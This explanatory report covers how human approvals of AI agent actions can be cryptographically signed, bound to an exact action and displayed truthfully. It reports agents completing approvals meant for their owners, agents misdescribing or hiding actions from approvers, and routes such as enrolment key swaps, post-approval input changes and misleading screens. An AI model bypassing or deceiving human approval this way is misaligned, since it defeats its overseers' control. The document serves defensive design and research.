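When a server signs for approvers, they don't have to look after keys. Ben can approve from any computer where he can log in, and he doesn't lose a signing key if he loses his phone. With remote signing, a provider's backups can preserve his key even if a machine fails. Central hardware is easier to guard than a key file on each employee's laptop, and a server can enforce limits before it signs, such as DigiCert's limits on dates and the number of signatures.

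Withdrawing a person's power to approve is simpler too. When Ben leaves the company, the operator closes his account and the server stops signing for him. Ben never had a key, so verifiers don't need to learn that it is no longer valid. For remote signing, eIDAS says that a qualified provider that decides to revoke a certificate must publish the revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request. If Ben held his own key, each verifier would need up-to-date information about cancelled keys. Schrock acknowledges that a receipt in his format still passes an offline check even if the approver's key was cancelled an hour after the action.

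Revocation does not undo earlier signatures under either arrangement. GitHub checks a commit's signature when the commit arrives and stores the result permanently, even if the owner later revokes the key. This keeps a project's history readable after people leave. It also means that if a thief signs a commit before anyone notices the theft, the commit keeps its "Verified" badge.

The main drawback of server signing with the operator's own key is that all approvals depend on one system. Whoever controls it can approve in any employee's name. If people signed with keys on their own devices, an attacker would have to steal or misuse those keys one by one. Suppose the deletion leads to a lawsuit in which Ben's employer claims he approved it and Ben denies it. The only evidence is a record that his employer could have produced without him, so it can't settle the dispute.

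Schrock's draft sorts approvers' keys by who holds them. In class C, the operator holds the key and signs for the approver after authenticating them. The draft labels this class "legacy", includes it only to describe existing systems and advises against it for new ones, because a compromised operator "can fabricate outright" under class C. Any receipt signed this way must carry the label, so a bank, for instance, could refuse to release a payment on a class C approval.

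Schrock's company develops a competing design, so he has a commercial interest in this ranking, but his point about fabrication holds for any approval signed with the operator's own key. The point is weaker against qualified remote signing, because the operator can't forge Ben's signature alone if an independent provider stores his key and requires his activation data. Such a key fits none of the draft's classes, because the other two are for keys on the approver's own devices. If the operator and the provider are the same company, the auditor again depends on one organisation, although certification and regular audits give her more reason to trust it.

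The draft is therefore consistent with EU law. EU law determines the effect a court must give to a qualified signature, and it relies on supervision to ensure that providers act honestly. A verifier can use Schrock's classes to see how far the evidence depends on the operator. A qualified remote signature can bind Ben as firmly as a handwritten one, but an auditor still has to rely on the provider's certification to conclude that he authorised it.

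Keeping the signing key from the operator also fails if the operator alone decides which key belongs to whom, because it could register its own key under Ben's name and sign with that. Schrock therefore requires verifiers to treat approvals as operator assertion, equivalent to class C, if only the operator has signed the directory of approvers' keys, even when each approver signs on their own device. His reference software does not yet implement this rule.

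## Approvals signed with a key the person holds

If Ben signs with a key on his own phone, the operator can request his approval of the deletion but can't produce it without him. Most current designs use passkeys for this, because phones, laptops and browsers already support them for logging in.

### A passkey approval from enrolment to verification

Passkeys follow a web standard called WebAuthn, which describes how a website and a user's device create and use a pair of keys. The device can be a phone, a laptop or a security key, a small gadget that plugs into a USB port or taps against a phone. W3C, the body that develops web standards, finished the third version of WebAuthn in 2026.

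Ben enrols once. He logs in to the approval site, and the site requests a new passkey. His phone generates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site, which stores it under his name. According to W3C's *Web Authentication*, only web addresses that belong to the same site can use the passkey, so a lookalike site can't get a signature from it, even if the page fools Ben.

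When Ana's agent requests the deletion, the site sends Ben's phone a challenge, which is a value to sign. At login, the challenge is a random number, so nobody can reuse an old signature. For an approval, the site derives the challenge from the action. In Schrock's format, the challenge is the digest that the approver has to sign. Kodathala and colleagues built a test system called Agent Step-Up, in which the challenge is a digest of several fields, including the action digest, the request number and a fresh random number. The agent receives only the request number. Ben opens the approval page on his phone, and nothing on that page passes through the agent.

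The phone then asks for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. This gesture unlocks the private key, and the fingerprint itself stays on the phone. The phone signs two pieces of data joined together:

- signature = Sign(Ben's private key, authenticator data + digest of the client data)

The browser assembles the client data, which contain the challenge and the site's address. The phone supplies the authenticator data, which include the user-verification flag, a bit that records whether the phone checked the gesture.

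To verify the approval, the server checks the signature with Ben's stored public key. It also recomputes the challenge from the action, compares it with the one Ben signed, and confirms the address and the flag. In Agent Step-Up the whole check takes about 3.4 milliseconds on a laptop. An auditor can repeat the signature check years later without contacting the operator if she has the public key and the site's identifier. Schrock has approvers sign their refusals too, so Ben could prove that he turned a request down.

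### The user-verification flag and hardware attestation

A security key can sign after just a touch, which shows that somebody was at the device. The user-verification flag shows that the device also checked a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. Schrock requires this check for every approval with a passkey, and verifiers must reject a signature without the flag. Because the flag is part of the signed data, neither the browser nor the server can switch it on afterwards. But the flag does not identify Ben, because if he tells a colleague his PIN, the colleague's approvals carry the same flag.

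The flag is also only as reliable as the device that sets it. An ordinary program can generate a key pair, pose as a security key and set the flag without checking anything. Hardware attestation guards against this. The manufacturer builds a signing key into the device, and at enrolment the device uses that key to sign a statement that it generated Ben's new key itself. The site checks the statement against the manufacturer's published certificate. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) names YubiKeys and Ledger cryptocurrency wallets among the devices that can sign such a statement. Phones offer something similar, with Google or Apple vouching for the key.

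Schrock recommends that organisations collect attestation at enrolment but does not require it. Without attestation, a verifier can confirm that a signature has the right form for a passkey, but not that a device produced it.

### Device-bound, synced and software keys

A device-bound key never leaves the hardware that generated it, so even its owner can't copy it. Anyone who wants to sign with Ben's key needs his device and his PIN or fingerprint.

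Synced passkeys are more convenient. Apple, Google and several password managers copy them between a person's devices through an online account, so Ben can continue on a new phone after he loses the old one. But this also puts the key in more places. An attacker who takes over the account and passes its recovery checks may obtain the key, and Ben may sync it to a computer that runs an agent. An approval site can refuse synced passkeys by checking the authenticator data, which show whether a passkey can be backed up.

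A software key is a file or an entry in a password store on the user's computer. Any program running under the user's account can usually read the key or use it to sign something.

Developers can set Git to sign every commit automatically with their own key, which is often a file in their home folder. If the file has a passphrase, the developer usually types it once and a helper program remembers it for a while. If Ana uses this setup and runs a coding agent in her terminal, Git signs the agent's commits with her key, and GitHub gives them the same "Verified" badge as commits she wrote and checked herself.

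Ana could give the agent its own key, which would at least separate its commits from hers. She could also move her key to a security key that requires a touch for each signature. The agent could then no longer sign with her key without her touch, but she would still have to know which commit she was signing.

Schrock accepts software keys where passkeys are impractical, for example on an approval terminal without a browser. The receipt must then record the lower assurance.

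### Security keys that sign single actions

On 21 July 2026, the security-key maker Yubico released the YubiKey 5.8 firmware. Yubico (2026) presents it as a step from secure login to approving individual actions, including actions by AI agents.

A passkey can already sign the digest of one action, as in Schrock's format and Agent Step-Up. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that an ordinary passkey signature covers the site's data only inside a wrapper, so only software made for passkeys can verify it. With a new extension called previewSign, the key signs exactly the bytes it receives, and any standard tool can verify the result. The key could therefore sign a PDF contract or a software release as well as an approval. The user touches the key once during setup and once for every signature.

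After the setup, a server can derive any number of new public keys without the YubiKey, and outsiders can't tell that two of them belong to the same device. That protects someone who shows a digital identity card to many services. For approvals, the company wants to link the keys to a person, so it would have to record which derived keys are Ben's. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* adds that the extension uses a separate credential that doesn't work for normal logins.

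A signature over the bare bytes does not cover the site's address or the user-verification flag, which are in the wrapper, so a verifier who needs them has to get them some other way. The YubiKey has no screen, so Ben has to trust his computer to show him what he is signing. An article reposted by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, claims that a touch proves that a human "consciously authorized that specific action". The signature is evidence only that someone touched Ben's key to sign those bytes.

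Yubico warns developers not to use the extension in production yet, because the extension and its algorithm will change before general release. It has proposed the extension for the fourth version of WebAuthn. Yubico's FIPS series, which holds a US government security certification, remains on the older firmware. The uses so far are prototypes. At a hackathon described in Yubico's *Code and connections*, several teams required a physical tap before an agent could transfer money or modify a database.

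### Who could forge Ben's approval

How far a record can be trusted depends on who might want to fake it. An administrator of the approval platform can change its software and its database. Someone who steals Ben's session token can act in his logged-in session but does not have his computer. Software running as Ben, whether malware or an agent, can do anything his account can do on his computer. A device thief has physical possession of his phone or laptop.

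The comparison below assumes that the right public key is on file for Ben. It also assumes that the remote-signing provider is independent of the operator and has Ben authorise each signature on his phone, and that a device-bound key requires his PIN or fingerprint for every signature.

| Who tries to forge an approval | Unsigned record | Operator's key | Remote signing | Software key | Device-bound key |
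|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform administrator | Can add a row | Can have the server sign | Only by deceiving Ben | Only by deceiving Ben | Only by deceiving Ben |
| Thief of a logged-in session | Can click "approve" | Can click "approve", unless each approval needs a password | Only if Ben authorises it | No | No |
| Software running as Ben | Can click "approve" | Can click "approve" | Only by deceiving Ben | Can sign silently | Only by deceiving Ben |
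| Thief of the device | If it is unlocked and logged in | If it is unlocked and logged in | Needs Ben's PIN or fingerprint | If the thief can open the key file | Needs Ben's PIN or fingerprint |

A software key protects Ben against the operator about as well as a device-bound key does, but it does not protect him from programs on his own computer, where a personal agent runs. Under these assumptions, remote signing does nearly as well as a device-bound key, but it loses most of its advantage if Ben authorises signatures on that same computer.

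"Deceiving Ben" means showing him one action while he signs another. No kind of key prevents this. The fix is in how the system displays the action.

The protection shown in the last three columns also depends on how passkeys are enrolled. If a session token is enough to register a new passkey in Ben's name, someone who steals the token can register one and sign with it.

### Why a trusted device is necessary but not sufficient

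In tests by Breckenridge and colleagues, agents sometimes completed approvals meant for their owners. The researchers then asked what an approval system needs if the agent may control the user's whole computer.

Their model has three parties: a person, the person's computer, and a service that carries out the action only after approval. Everything between the person and the service passes through the computer, and the agent controls the computer completely. The model sets two conditions for a secure system:

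- **Completeness:** if an honest person approves an action, the service accepts the approval.
- **Approval-binding:** the service never accepts an approval for an action that the person did not see and approve.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no system with only these three parties can meet both. The person starts without any secret, and whatever they learn later has passed through the computer, where the agent can read it. The agent can therefore work out what the person would send to approve an action and send it itself. The service receives the same message either way. A password doesn't change this, because Ben would have to set it and type it on the computer that the agent controls.

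The model therefore needs a fourth party, a trusted device outside the agent's reach. Adding the device is not enough. The researchers prove that a secure system is possible if, and only if, the device has a protected link on each side:

- **With the person:** the device can show the person something that the agent can't read, or the person can tell the device something that the agent can't forge.
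- **With the service:** the service can send the device something that the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something that the agent can't forge.

When Ben enrols a new device, its public key travels to the service through his computer, a link that is easy to overlook. An agent on the computer could replace the key with its own public key and approve everything from then on without the device. Attestation prevents this swap by letting the service check that a genuine device made the key it received. Under the theorem, another route that bypasses the computer would also work, such as Ben bringing the device to a help desk. The researchers' classification of devices does not cover enrolment in person.

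The paper also considers a person who wants to hand approvals over to the agent, out of laziness or to blame it later. If Ben can copy his key, he can give it to the agent and disown any approval by saying the agent made it. A system that withstands this is "strong" in the paper's terms and requires a key that even Ben can't extract. A "weak" system is secure only as long as Ben keeps the key to himself.

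| Device or method | Rating | Deciding property |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token with its own screen and keypad | Strong | Shows the action itself; attested key that can't leave the token |
| Ledger wallets with an app built for approvals | Strong | Same, but Ledger's current apps don't work this way |
| Ledger Nano X with a key derived from the recovery phrase | Weak | The owner can copy the key |
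| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Strong | Google or Apple vouches for the key; fingerprint or face scan for each approval |
| Security key without a screen | Neither | Attested key, but the user can't see what it signs |
| World app, which proves that a user is a unique human | Neither | Confirmation by a tap on the screen, which software can imitate |
| Push-approval app such as Duo Mobile | Neither | The service gets no proof that the genuine app made the key |
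| Codes from an authenticator app, text message or email | Neither | The code doesn't name the action, and no attested key is involved |

The rating of the screenless security key seems to conflict with Schrock's recommendation of such keys for approvals because the two use different criteria. Schrock's classes describe only who holds the key, and a security key does very well on that count. Breckenridge and colleagues also ask whether the person can tell what they are approving on a computer they can't trust, which Schrock treats as a separate matter with its own optional evidence. On Breckenridge and colleagues' analysis, a YubiKey gives good evidence against a dishonest operator but doesn't protect Ben from an agent that controls the screen in front of him.

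Countersign shows that ordinary phones can be enough for signing approvals. Its core takes about 800 lines of code on the server and 150 in each of the Android and iPhone apps. The Android version is stronger because the phone's secure hardware enforces the biometric check for each signature and reports this in the attestation. On an iPhone, the service has to rely on the app to enforce the check, and it can't detect whether someone has tampered with the operating system. An attestation also describes a phone at only one moment. The Android version requests a new one at each approval, but even a new one can miss a break-in that happened since the phone last started. The iPhone version doesn't renew its attestation after enrolment.

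The theorem holds only if the service is honest and carries out exactly what the person approved, and the agent cannot press physical buttons. The model includes only one person, so the theorem does not rule out Ben lending his device to a colleague. The researchers also leave aside whether approvers pay attention.

### What a second device added in tests

Kodathala and colleagues report a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They compared two versions of an approval system. In one, the approver confirmed on a phone with a passkey. In the other, trusted software on the machine running the agent displayed the same description of the action, and the approver confirmed there without a signature. The outcomes matched in 137 of 140 comparisons across scripted scenarios, and in every comparison based on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. The three exceptions came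 from an option, available only in the phone version, to approve similar actions in advance. The researchers conclude that the second device added nothing measurable.

The approvers in this comparison were programs with assumed error rates, and in another part of the study they were language models. No people took part, so the result doesn't show whether picking up a phone makes a person look more closely.

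The two findings are compatible because they start from different assumptions. In the tests, the agent was hostile, but the researchers never let it take over the machine's display. The confirmation on that machine was therefore trustworthy by design, and using a phone could not improve on it. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent also controls the display and the keyboard, so no confirmation on that machine can be trusted. The tests provide little evidence about that case, and the theorem doesn't show how often it occurs.

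A company needs to know whether an agent can reach the screen and input of the machine on which the approver decides. An agent that operates the user's mouse and keyboard can. A coding agent confined to a closed-off part of the system may not be able to, unless it finds a way out. In the running example, Ana's agent works on her computer and Ben decides on his, so the agent is already separate from the machine Ben uses. Having Ben decide on a phone would add protection only if an agent or malware also ran on his computer.

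The phone has another benefit that attack success rates don't measure. The passkey produced a record that an outsider can check, while the confirmation on the agent's machine left no signature. Kodathala and colleagues consider the second device worthwhile when the agent's machine may be compromised or when someone else will need to see the approval later.

Developers who need that evidence have to produce it themselves, since none of the ten agent runtimes in the same researchers' audit appears to produce an approval record a third party could verify. The audit also tested whether the action that runs is the one the person approved. Of the eight approval mechanisms where the researchers could measure this, three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to change after approval. Adding Ben's signature to one of those four would help only if the executor also compared the signed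 digest with the action it was about to perform.

The researchers say a team can close several of the gaps by carefully displaying the action's inputs, storing each approval with a one-time number, and resuming paused runs only from a trusted service.

### Lost devices, enrolment and unattended work

A device-bound key has no copy, so if Ben loses his phone, the deletion waits until he enrols another device or someone else with the right to approve takes over. The usual precaution is to enrol a second device in advance and keep it somewhere safe. His earlier approvals remain verifiable. In Schrock's format, the directory of approvers' keys records an end date for the old key, and verifiers check each approval against the key that was valid when the system issued the request.

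Recovery is harder to get right than replacement. If a texted code is enough to restore Ben's power to approve, an attacker who gets that code doesn't need his key. Breckenridge and colleagues observe that push-approval apps often fall back on text messages, backups or codes that users can export. They accept this for logins, where people need to get back into their accounts, but find that it defeats the purpose of a protected approval. Countersign has no recovery procedure yet. According to the researchers, one would have to repeat something like enrolment, with the same checks. In a company this could mean an hour's wait or a trip to the office, and approvers will press for a shortcut.

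Enrolment takes work. In Agent Step-Up, nobody can register a person's first passkey without a one-time token sent over a separate channel. Somebody has to send each approver a token and separately verify that person's identity. Countersign relies on Google's or Apple's servers for attestation, so it can't enrol a phone while they are down. Using phones saves the company from buying new hardware, whereas a bank or an employer has to issue each person a hardware token such as the Talisman. The new YubiKey firmware may make enrolment somewhat easier for companies with several systems. According to Yubico, one key can now use enterprise attestation, which identifies the individual device, with 16 sites instead of 2. An IT department could use this to confirm that the key enrolled for Ben is the one it gave him.

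Unattended work conflicts with the purpose of a personal key. If Ana's agent reaches the deletion at three in the morning, it has to wait until Ben wakes up. If an agent needs sixty approvals in a night, someone has to scan their fingerprint sixty times.

Agent Step-Up reduces the number of signatures by letting one cover several similar actions when the approver ticks "allow similar". Ben could approve up to five payments to one supplier, each of up to 200 dollars, to be made before the evening. Only the amount and free text such as a memo may vary, within limits. The recipient and the account stay fixed, and the signature covers all these terms. The permission is valid for one tool and one session.

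Such a permission increases the effect of a single decision. In one of the researchers' scenarios, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 20% to zero when a simulated approver read the main fields of each request. When the simulated approver often approved without reading, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions. These figures rest on assumed error rates, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how people would behave.

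A company could also install a software key that approves overnight requests according to a rule. The signatures would verify, and the agent would not have to wait. But each record would show only that a program had applied the rule, so an auditor should not count it as Ben's approval, even if the key is registered in his name.

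## Tying the approval to one exact action and showing it truthfully

When Ben signs with his own key, an auditor can be fairly sure that his device took part. She also needs to know which deletion the signature covers and whether Ben's screen described that deletion correctly. Cryptography can tie the signature to one exact deletion, but what Ben saw depends on the software that displays the approval page.

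### From a database command to a signed object

Ana's agent wants to send the database one line: `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN legacy_code`. That line doesn't name the database, the requester or the rule that calls for approval, so a signature over it would leave a lot open. Schrock's format starts instead from a structured description. For this request it could read as follows (the values are invented, and the example leaves out the format's version number):

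```
{
  "action_type": "column.drop",
  "target": { "system": "production-db",
              "resource": "table/customers" },
  "parameters": { "column": "legacy_code" },
  "initiator": "agent-of-ana",
  "policy_id": "production-deletions@v7",
  "requested_at": "2026-10-05T14:20:00Z"
}
```

To fix the order and spacing of the fields, Schrock prescribes the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules that gives any text in this notation exactly one written form. The rules sort the fields by name and remove the spaces between them:

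```
{"action_type":"column.drop","initiator":"agent-of-ana",
"parameters":{"column":"legacy_code"},
"policy_id":"production-deletions@v7",
"requested_at":"2026-10-05T14:20:00Z",
"target":{"resource":"table/customers","system":"production-db"}}
```

(The line breaks are there only to fit the page.) SHA-256 turns this text into the action digest. The examples here use placeholders such as DIGEST-A instead of the 64-character digest that a real record would contain.

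If Ben signed only the action digest, his approval would have no end date and would not name the service that may act on it. Software therefore places the digest in a second object, the context, and Ben signs the digest of that:

```
{
  "action_hash": "DIGEST-A",
  "policy_id": "production-deletions@v7",
  "policy_hash": "DIGEST-P",
  "initiator": "agent-of-ana",
  "audience": "urn:example:deletion-service",
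  "approver": "ben",
  "nonce": "RANDOM-N",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-05T14:20:05Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-05T14:35:05Z"
}
```

The policy digest voids Ben's approval if the rules change before execution. The audience names the service that may act on the approval, here the small service that guards deletions in the production database. That service compares the audience with its own configured name and refuses an approval addressed to another service. It must not take that name from whoever presents the approval.

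The nonce is a one-time random number of at least 128 bits. It makes each signature request unique, even when two are otherwise identical, which helps the executor detect a second use. Schrock doesn't accept a time stamp alone as proof that an approval is fresh. The expiry gives Ben 15 minutes, as in Schrock's sample. A company whose approvers often answer the next morning would need a longer window.

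In short:

- action digest = SHA-256(canonical form of the action)
- context digest = SHA-256(canonical form of the context)
- Ben's passkey signs with the context digest as its challenge

Suppose the production database also holds a table called "customers_archive", with a column of the same name that the company must keep for tax reasons. After Ben signs, a fault or an attacker changes the table name in the request. The deletion service computes the digest of the action it is about to carry out and compares it with the one in Ben's context:

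| Check | Request names "customers" | Request names "customers_archive" |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the action about to run | DIGEST-A | DIGEST-B |
| Action digest in the context Ben signed | DIGEST-A | DIGEST-A |
| Result | Match | Mismatch, so the service refuses |

An attacker could also write DIGEST-B into the context, but that would change the context digest, and Ben's signature would no longer verify. The attacker would need a new signature from Ben to delete the archive column.

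The comparison has to happen at execution. In Agent Step-Up, a test system built by Kodathala and colleagues, a separate server stores the approved description and executes that copy. If the agent sends the action again with different inputs, the server reports a mismatch and nothing runs. The researchers scripted four attacks that take effect after approval, including changing the inputs and using an approval twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval was tied only to the agent's run or session, and none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. They say this result is expected because an approval that names the exact action can't be used for a different one.

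In the same researchers' audit of agent runtimes, the OpenAI Agents SDK refused to resume a run whose inputs differed from the approved ones. LangGraph executed whatever inputs were in the saved state when the run resumed.

### Names, numbers and facts that change

A canonical form fixes how software writes an action down, but not what the words refer to. An email address normally reaches the same mailbox in capitals or lower case, yet the two versions have different digests. A file path can later lead to a different file if someone redirects a link along the way. Agent Step-Up therefore converts addresses to lower case, writes out file paths in full and follows links, where it can, before it computes the digest. It also rejects any input that the tool's definition doesn't list, so an agent can't add a field that no rule covers.

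Programming languages write decimals differently, so the same number can produce different digests. In Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also ties approvals to a digest, three of five sample decimals would have produced a different digest in a checking program written in another language. The checker would then reject a genuine approval, which is inconvenient but not a security hole. Schrock's sample payment avoids the problem by storing the amount as text.

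Some details are too sensitive to store in every copy of a record. Schrock lets software replace an account number with a salted digest, which is a digest of the number combined with a random value, so that nobody can find the number by trying all the possibilities. The executor must still be able to recompute the digest. The approver needs to see the real number, because the digest doesn't show where the money is going.

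The digest also doesn't cover the state of the data. If another team fills "legacy_code" with new values after Ben signs, the description of the action stays the same and his approval still verifies. A company could add the table's current version number to the description, and the deletion service would then block the deletion if the table's structure had changed. Detecting new values in the column would need a different check, such as looking up when a program last wrote to it just before the deletion.

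### Dynamic linking in European payment law

Banks in the EU already have to tie a customer's approval to the details of a payment. The rule, known as dynamic linking, is in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). It builds on strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, something they have, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. Together these produce an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. For electronic payments made remotely, Article 5 adds four requirements:

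- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code the bank accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

If Ana approves 400 euros for a plumber and malware then changes the recipient's account, the code she produced doesn't match the altered payment. The bank must also protect the information on her screen against tampering at every stage of the authentication. The rule therefore covers both what the payer sees and what the code is tied to, and an approval system for agents has to get both right too.

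A signature over a full action digest covers every detail of the action, while dynamic linking covers only the amount and payee. Those two details are most of what matters in a bank transfer, but an email or a database command has no equivalent pair. Kodathala and colleagues tested a display that listed only the payee and amount, while the signature still covered everything. With a simulated approver that sometimes missed differences, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when the display listed every detail. These rates depend on how often the researchers assumed the approver would miss something, but it is plausible that showing fewer details lets more attacks through, since an approver can't object to a changed message body that isn't on the screen.

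Dynamic linking also requires less proof than a human-signed approval. According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method, and the code need not come from the payer's device, so a bank can compute it on its own server. This protects customers against altered payments, but it gives an outsider who doubts the bank no independent evidence that the customer approved.

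Batches of payments are harder. When a payer approves many transfers at once, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the specified payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, a single batch file may contain thousands of account numbers, and people in the market are worried about how to link a code to all of them. A digest makes the linking easy, since SHA-256 takes a file of any length. But a person who approves 3,000 transfers by their total has not looked at the individual payees.

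The name on the screen can mislead even when the account number behind it is fixed. A planned EU Payment Services Regulation would address part of this problem. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), an article in a legal directory, the regulation would extend existing checks of the payee's name and account identifier to more credit transfers. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and in mid-November the texts still had to go through the European Parliament.

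### How a valid signature can cover an action the person never saw

Because a passkey doesn't display the challenge it signs, the approval page can show "customers" while Ben's phone signs a context for "customers_archive". The signed digest matches the action, so the executor runs it.

Kodathala and colleagues made this gap precise with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols for every possible sequence of messages. Tamarin proved that every executed action was one the person had approved. The proof assumes, among other things, that the approval page shows the action that belongs to the challenge. Without that assumption, Tamarin found a counterexample in which the page shows one action and obtains a signature for another. It could still prove that the person's device had signed exactly this digest. A signature on its own shows only that much, so an auditor who wants to establish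 that the person approved the action also has to investigate the page.

An operator that controls the page could exploit the same gap. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, people authorized to approve transfers signed a different transaction from the one they believed they were approving.

### A trusted display

The usual remedy is a trusted display, a description of the action that software outside the agent's control produces from the action itself. Many approval requests instead contain the agent's own account of what it is about to do. Ana's agent might write: "Remove a leftover column that no program uses." That sentence names neither the table nor the database, and its claim about use may be wrong. A display built from the structured description would look more like this:

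```
DELETE A COLUMN
Column:        "legacy_code"
Table:         "customers"
Database:      "production-db"
Requested by:  "agent-of-ana"
Expires:       14:35 UTC

Explanation written by the agent (not verified):
"Remove a leftover column that no program uses."
```

Schrock requires the signing software to build its display from the same description it hashes, never from separately supplied text. The agent may add a reason of up to 280 characters, which the software must mark as untrusted. The reason is part of the signed context, so an auditor can later check what the agent claimed when it requested approval.

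Building the display from the action isn't enough if two different actions can look alike. Kodathala and colleagues found an example in the form that the Model Context Protocol offers for asking users questions. The software passes on whatever text the tool's provider writes. In their test, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. (The protocol's own specification directs sensitive requests to a separate web page.)

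Their own display follows rules meant to prevent this. It puts values in quotation marks and states their type, replaces invisible characters with visible marks, and shortens long values, adding a warning and a button to expand them. The title lists every recipient or account the action affects. Input names that the agent chose appear in a separate section so that approvers can't mistake them for the system's labels. The agent's explanation stays hidden until the approver opens it.

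A display made only from the action leaves out the consequences. The command to drop the column doesn't show that the table has 4 million rows, or that a billing job reads the column once a year. For Ben to see these facts, the deletion service has to look them up itself, because a row count from the agent would be as unreliable as the agent's explanation. Including the facts in the signed context would also preserve them for the auditor.

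"Trusted" here means that the agent can't alter the display, though the operator still could. For valuable actions, Schrock requires two further measures. The company registers the display template as part of the policy, so that the policy digest in Ben's context covers the rules for drawing the screen. Above a threshold that the company sets, Ben must also see the essential details on a second display that the operator doesn't write. For example, the deletion service could send the table and column names straight to his phone. To mislead him, the operator would then have to falsify both displays.

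### What evidence of display can and cannot prove

An auditor who arrives six months later can't look at Ben's screen, so Schrock's draft offers an optional record. The signing software turns the action into display text by fixed rules, computes a digest of that text and includes it in the context, so Ben's signature covers it. In one version of the scheme, the software also signs a statement about the display with its own key. A verifier repeats the conversion from the action, compares the digests and checks the statement with a key it already trusts, because a forger could supply a key with the evidence.

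The draft gives a separate label to each of the three ways the check can fail: the policy requires display evidence but there is none, the text belongs to a different action, or the evidence comes from software that the verifier has no reason to trust. The difference matters in an investigation because missing evidence may be a configuration mistake, while text for another action suggests a serious fault or an attack.

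If the check succeeds, the auditor knows that trusted software linked this text to this action, but not that the text reached the screen. Malware on Ben's computer could have covered the window, or the operating system could have drawn something else. A device with its own screen and buttons reduces this risk because less software handles the text before the person sees it. No record of this kind shows that Ben read or understood the text, and Schrock states both limits.

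### Fifteen language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a trusted display helps when language models act as the approver. Some products already send approvals to a model instead of a person, and the result applies directly to them. The study included no people, so its figures do not estimate how often people would catch the same requests.

The researchers showed 15 models from 9 companies a user's task and an agent's request, and asked them to approve or refuse the request. Of the requests, 23 were harmful and 11 were harmless but resembled harmful ones. Each model judged every request under three conditions: with only the agent's description, with a trusted display that included the agent's explanation, and with a trusted display that left it out.

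| | Agent's description only | Trusted display |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Range across the 15 models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |

In one request, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent also sent a copy to an outside address, but its description left that out. All 15 models approved the request based on the description but refused it when the display listed both recipients.

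Much of the gain comes from information that the agent's description lacked. When the agent left out the harmful detail, no model caught it from the description, and no approver could have. When the description repeated a suspicious web address, the models caught 96% of the requests without a trusted display. With the display, the models' catch rate was lowest, at 88%, on requests where someone had replaced a value with another plausible one. That case deserves attention in practice, since "customers_archive" is also a plausible table name.

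The 16% rate of wrong refusals is partly due to placeholder text in the message bodies. The researchers used it to avoid real content, and the trusted display showed it while the agent's description did not. The model gave the placeholder as its reason in 88 of the 103 wrong refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders matter much less for the catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss. A real display would also show odd but harmless details, so some extra refusals are likely, but the test doesn't show how many.

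Removing the agent's explanation from the screen made almost no difference for these models. Simulated approvers behaved differently because the researchers had programmed them to. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the researchers had the agent lie about its actions. An approver that always compared the display with the task let 3% of attacks through, against 54% when it saw only the agent's description. An approver that believed the agent's words whenever they were visible let 54% through, both with the description alone and with the display plus the explanation. Removing the explanation cut that figure to 5%. Only tests with people can show whether human approvers are closer to the comparing program or the believing one.

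### Approvals given in advance, within limits

Ben can't look at a display while he is asleep, and a shopper may want an agent to buy a ticket the moment the price falls. In such cases a person can sign limits beforehand and let the agent act within them. If Ana's agent is to clear out old import tables overnight, Ben might sign the following the evening before:

```
{
  "allowed_action": "column.drop",
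  "system": "production-db",
  "tables": ["import_2022", "import_2023"],
  "max_uses": 5,
  "expires_at": "2026-10-06T06:00:00Z",
  "audience": "urn:example:deletion-service"
}
```

At execution, a single approval requires the digest of the action to equal the digest that Ben signed. For an advance approval, the executor verifies Ben's signature on the limits, then checks that the action satisfies all of them and that uses remain. A program must be able to test each limit. "Only unused columns" would not qualify, because it would leave the agent to decide what counts as unused.

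Payment law has long allowed arrangements of this kind. Under the same regulation, a bank may skip strong authentication for payees on a list the customer created, and for later payments in a series of the same amount to the same payee. The customer must use strong authentication to set up or change the list or the series. The trusted-payee rule sets no maximum amount, so it relies on the choice of payee, while in a series only the date can vary. When a card payer agrees to have funds blocked, as hotels often ask, the code is specific to the blocked amount.

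In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as Kodathala and colleagues describe it, a buyer who is present sees the exact purchase on a trusted screen and signs it, typically with a key in protected hardware. A buyer who will be absent instead signs an open mandate, which sets limits on the purchase. For example, it could allow one pair of running shoes from either of two shops for up to 120 euros before Friday.

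The researchers tested AP2's reference software on their own machines. It rejected every attempt to use a payee or currency that differed from the signed mandate, but they found two weaknesses. First, the sample approval screen shows a name the merchant chose, while the payment depends on the merchant's identifier, so two merchants can look the same to the buyer. Second, the mandate's budget limits total spending only if the company that installs AP2 stores past payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget both pass, even if their total exceeds it. This is an example of a missing limit on combined actions, which Surapani and colleagues count among the main gaps in agent authorization.

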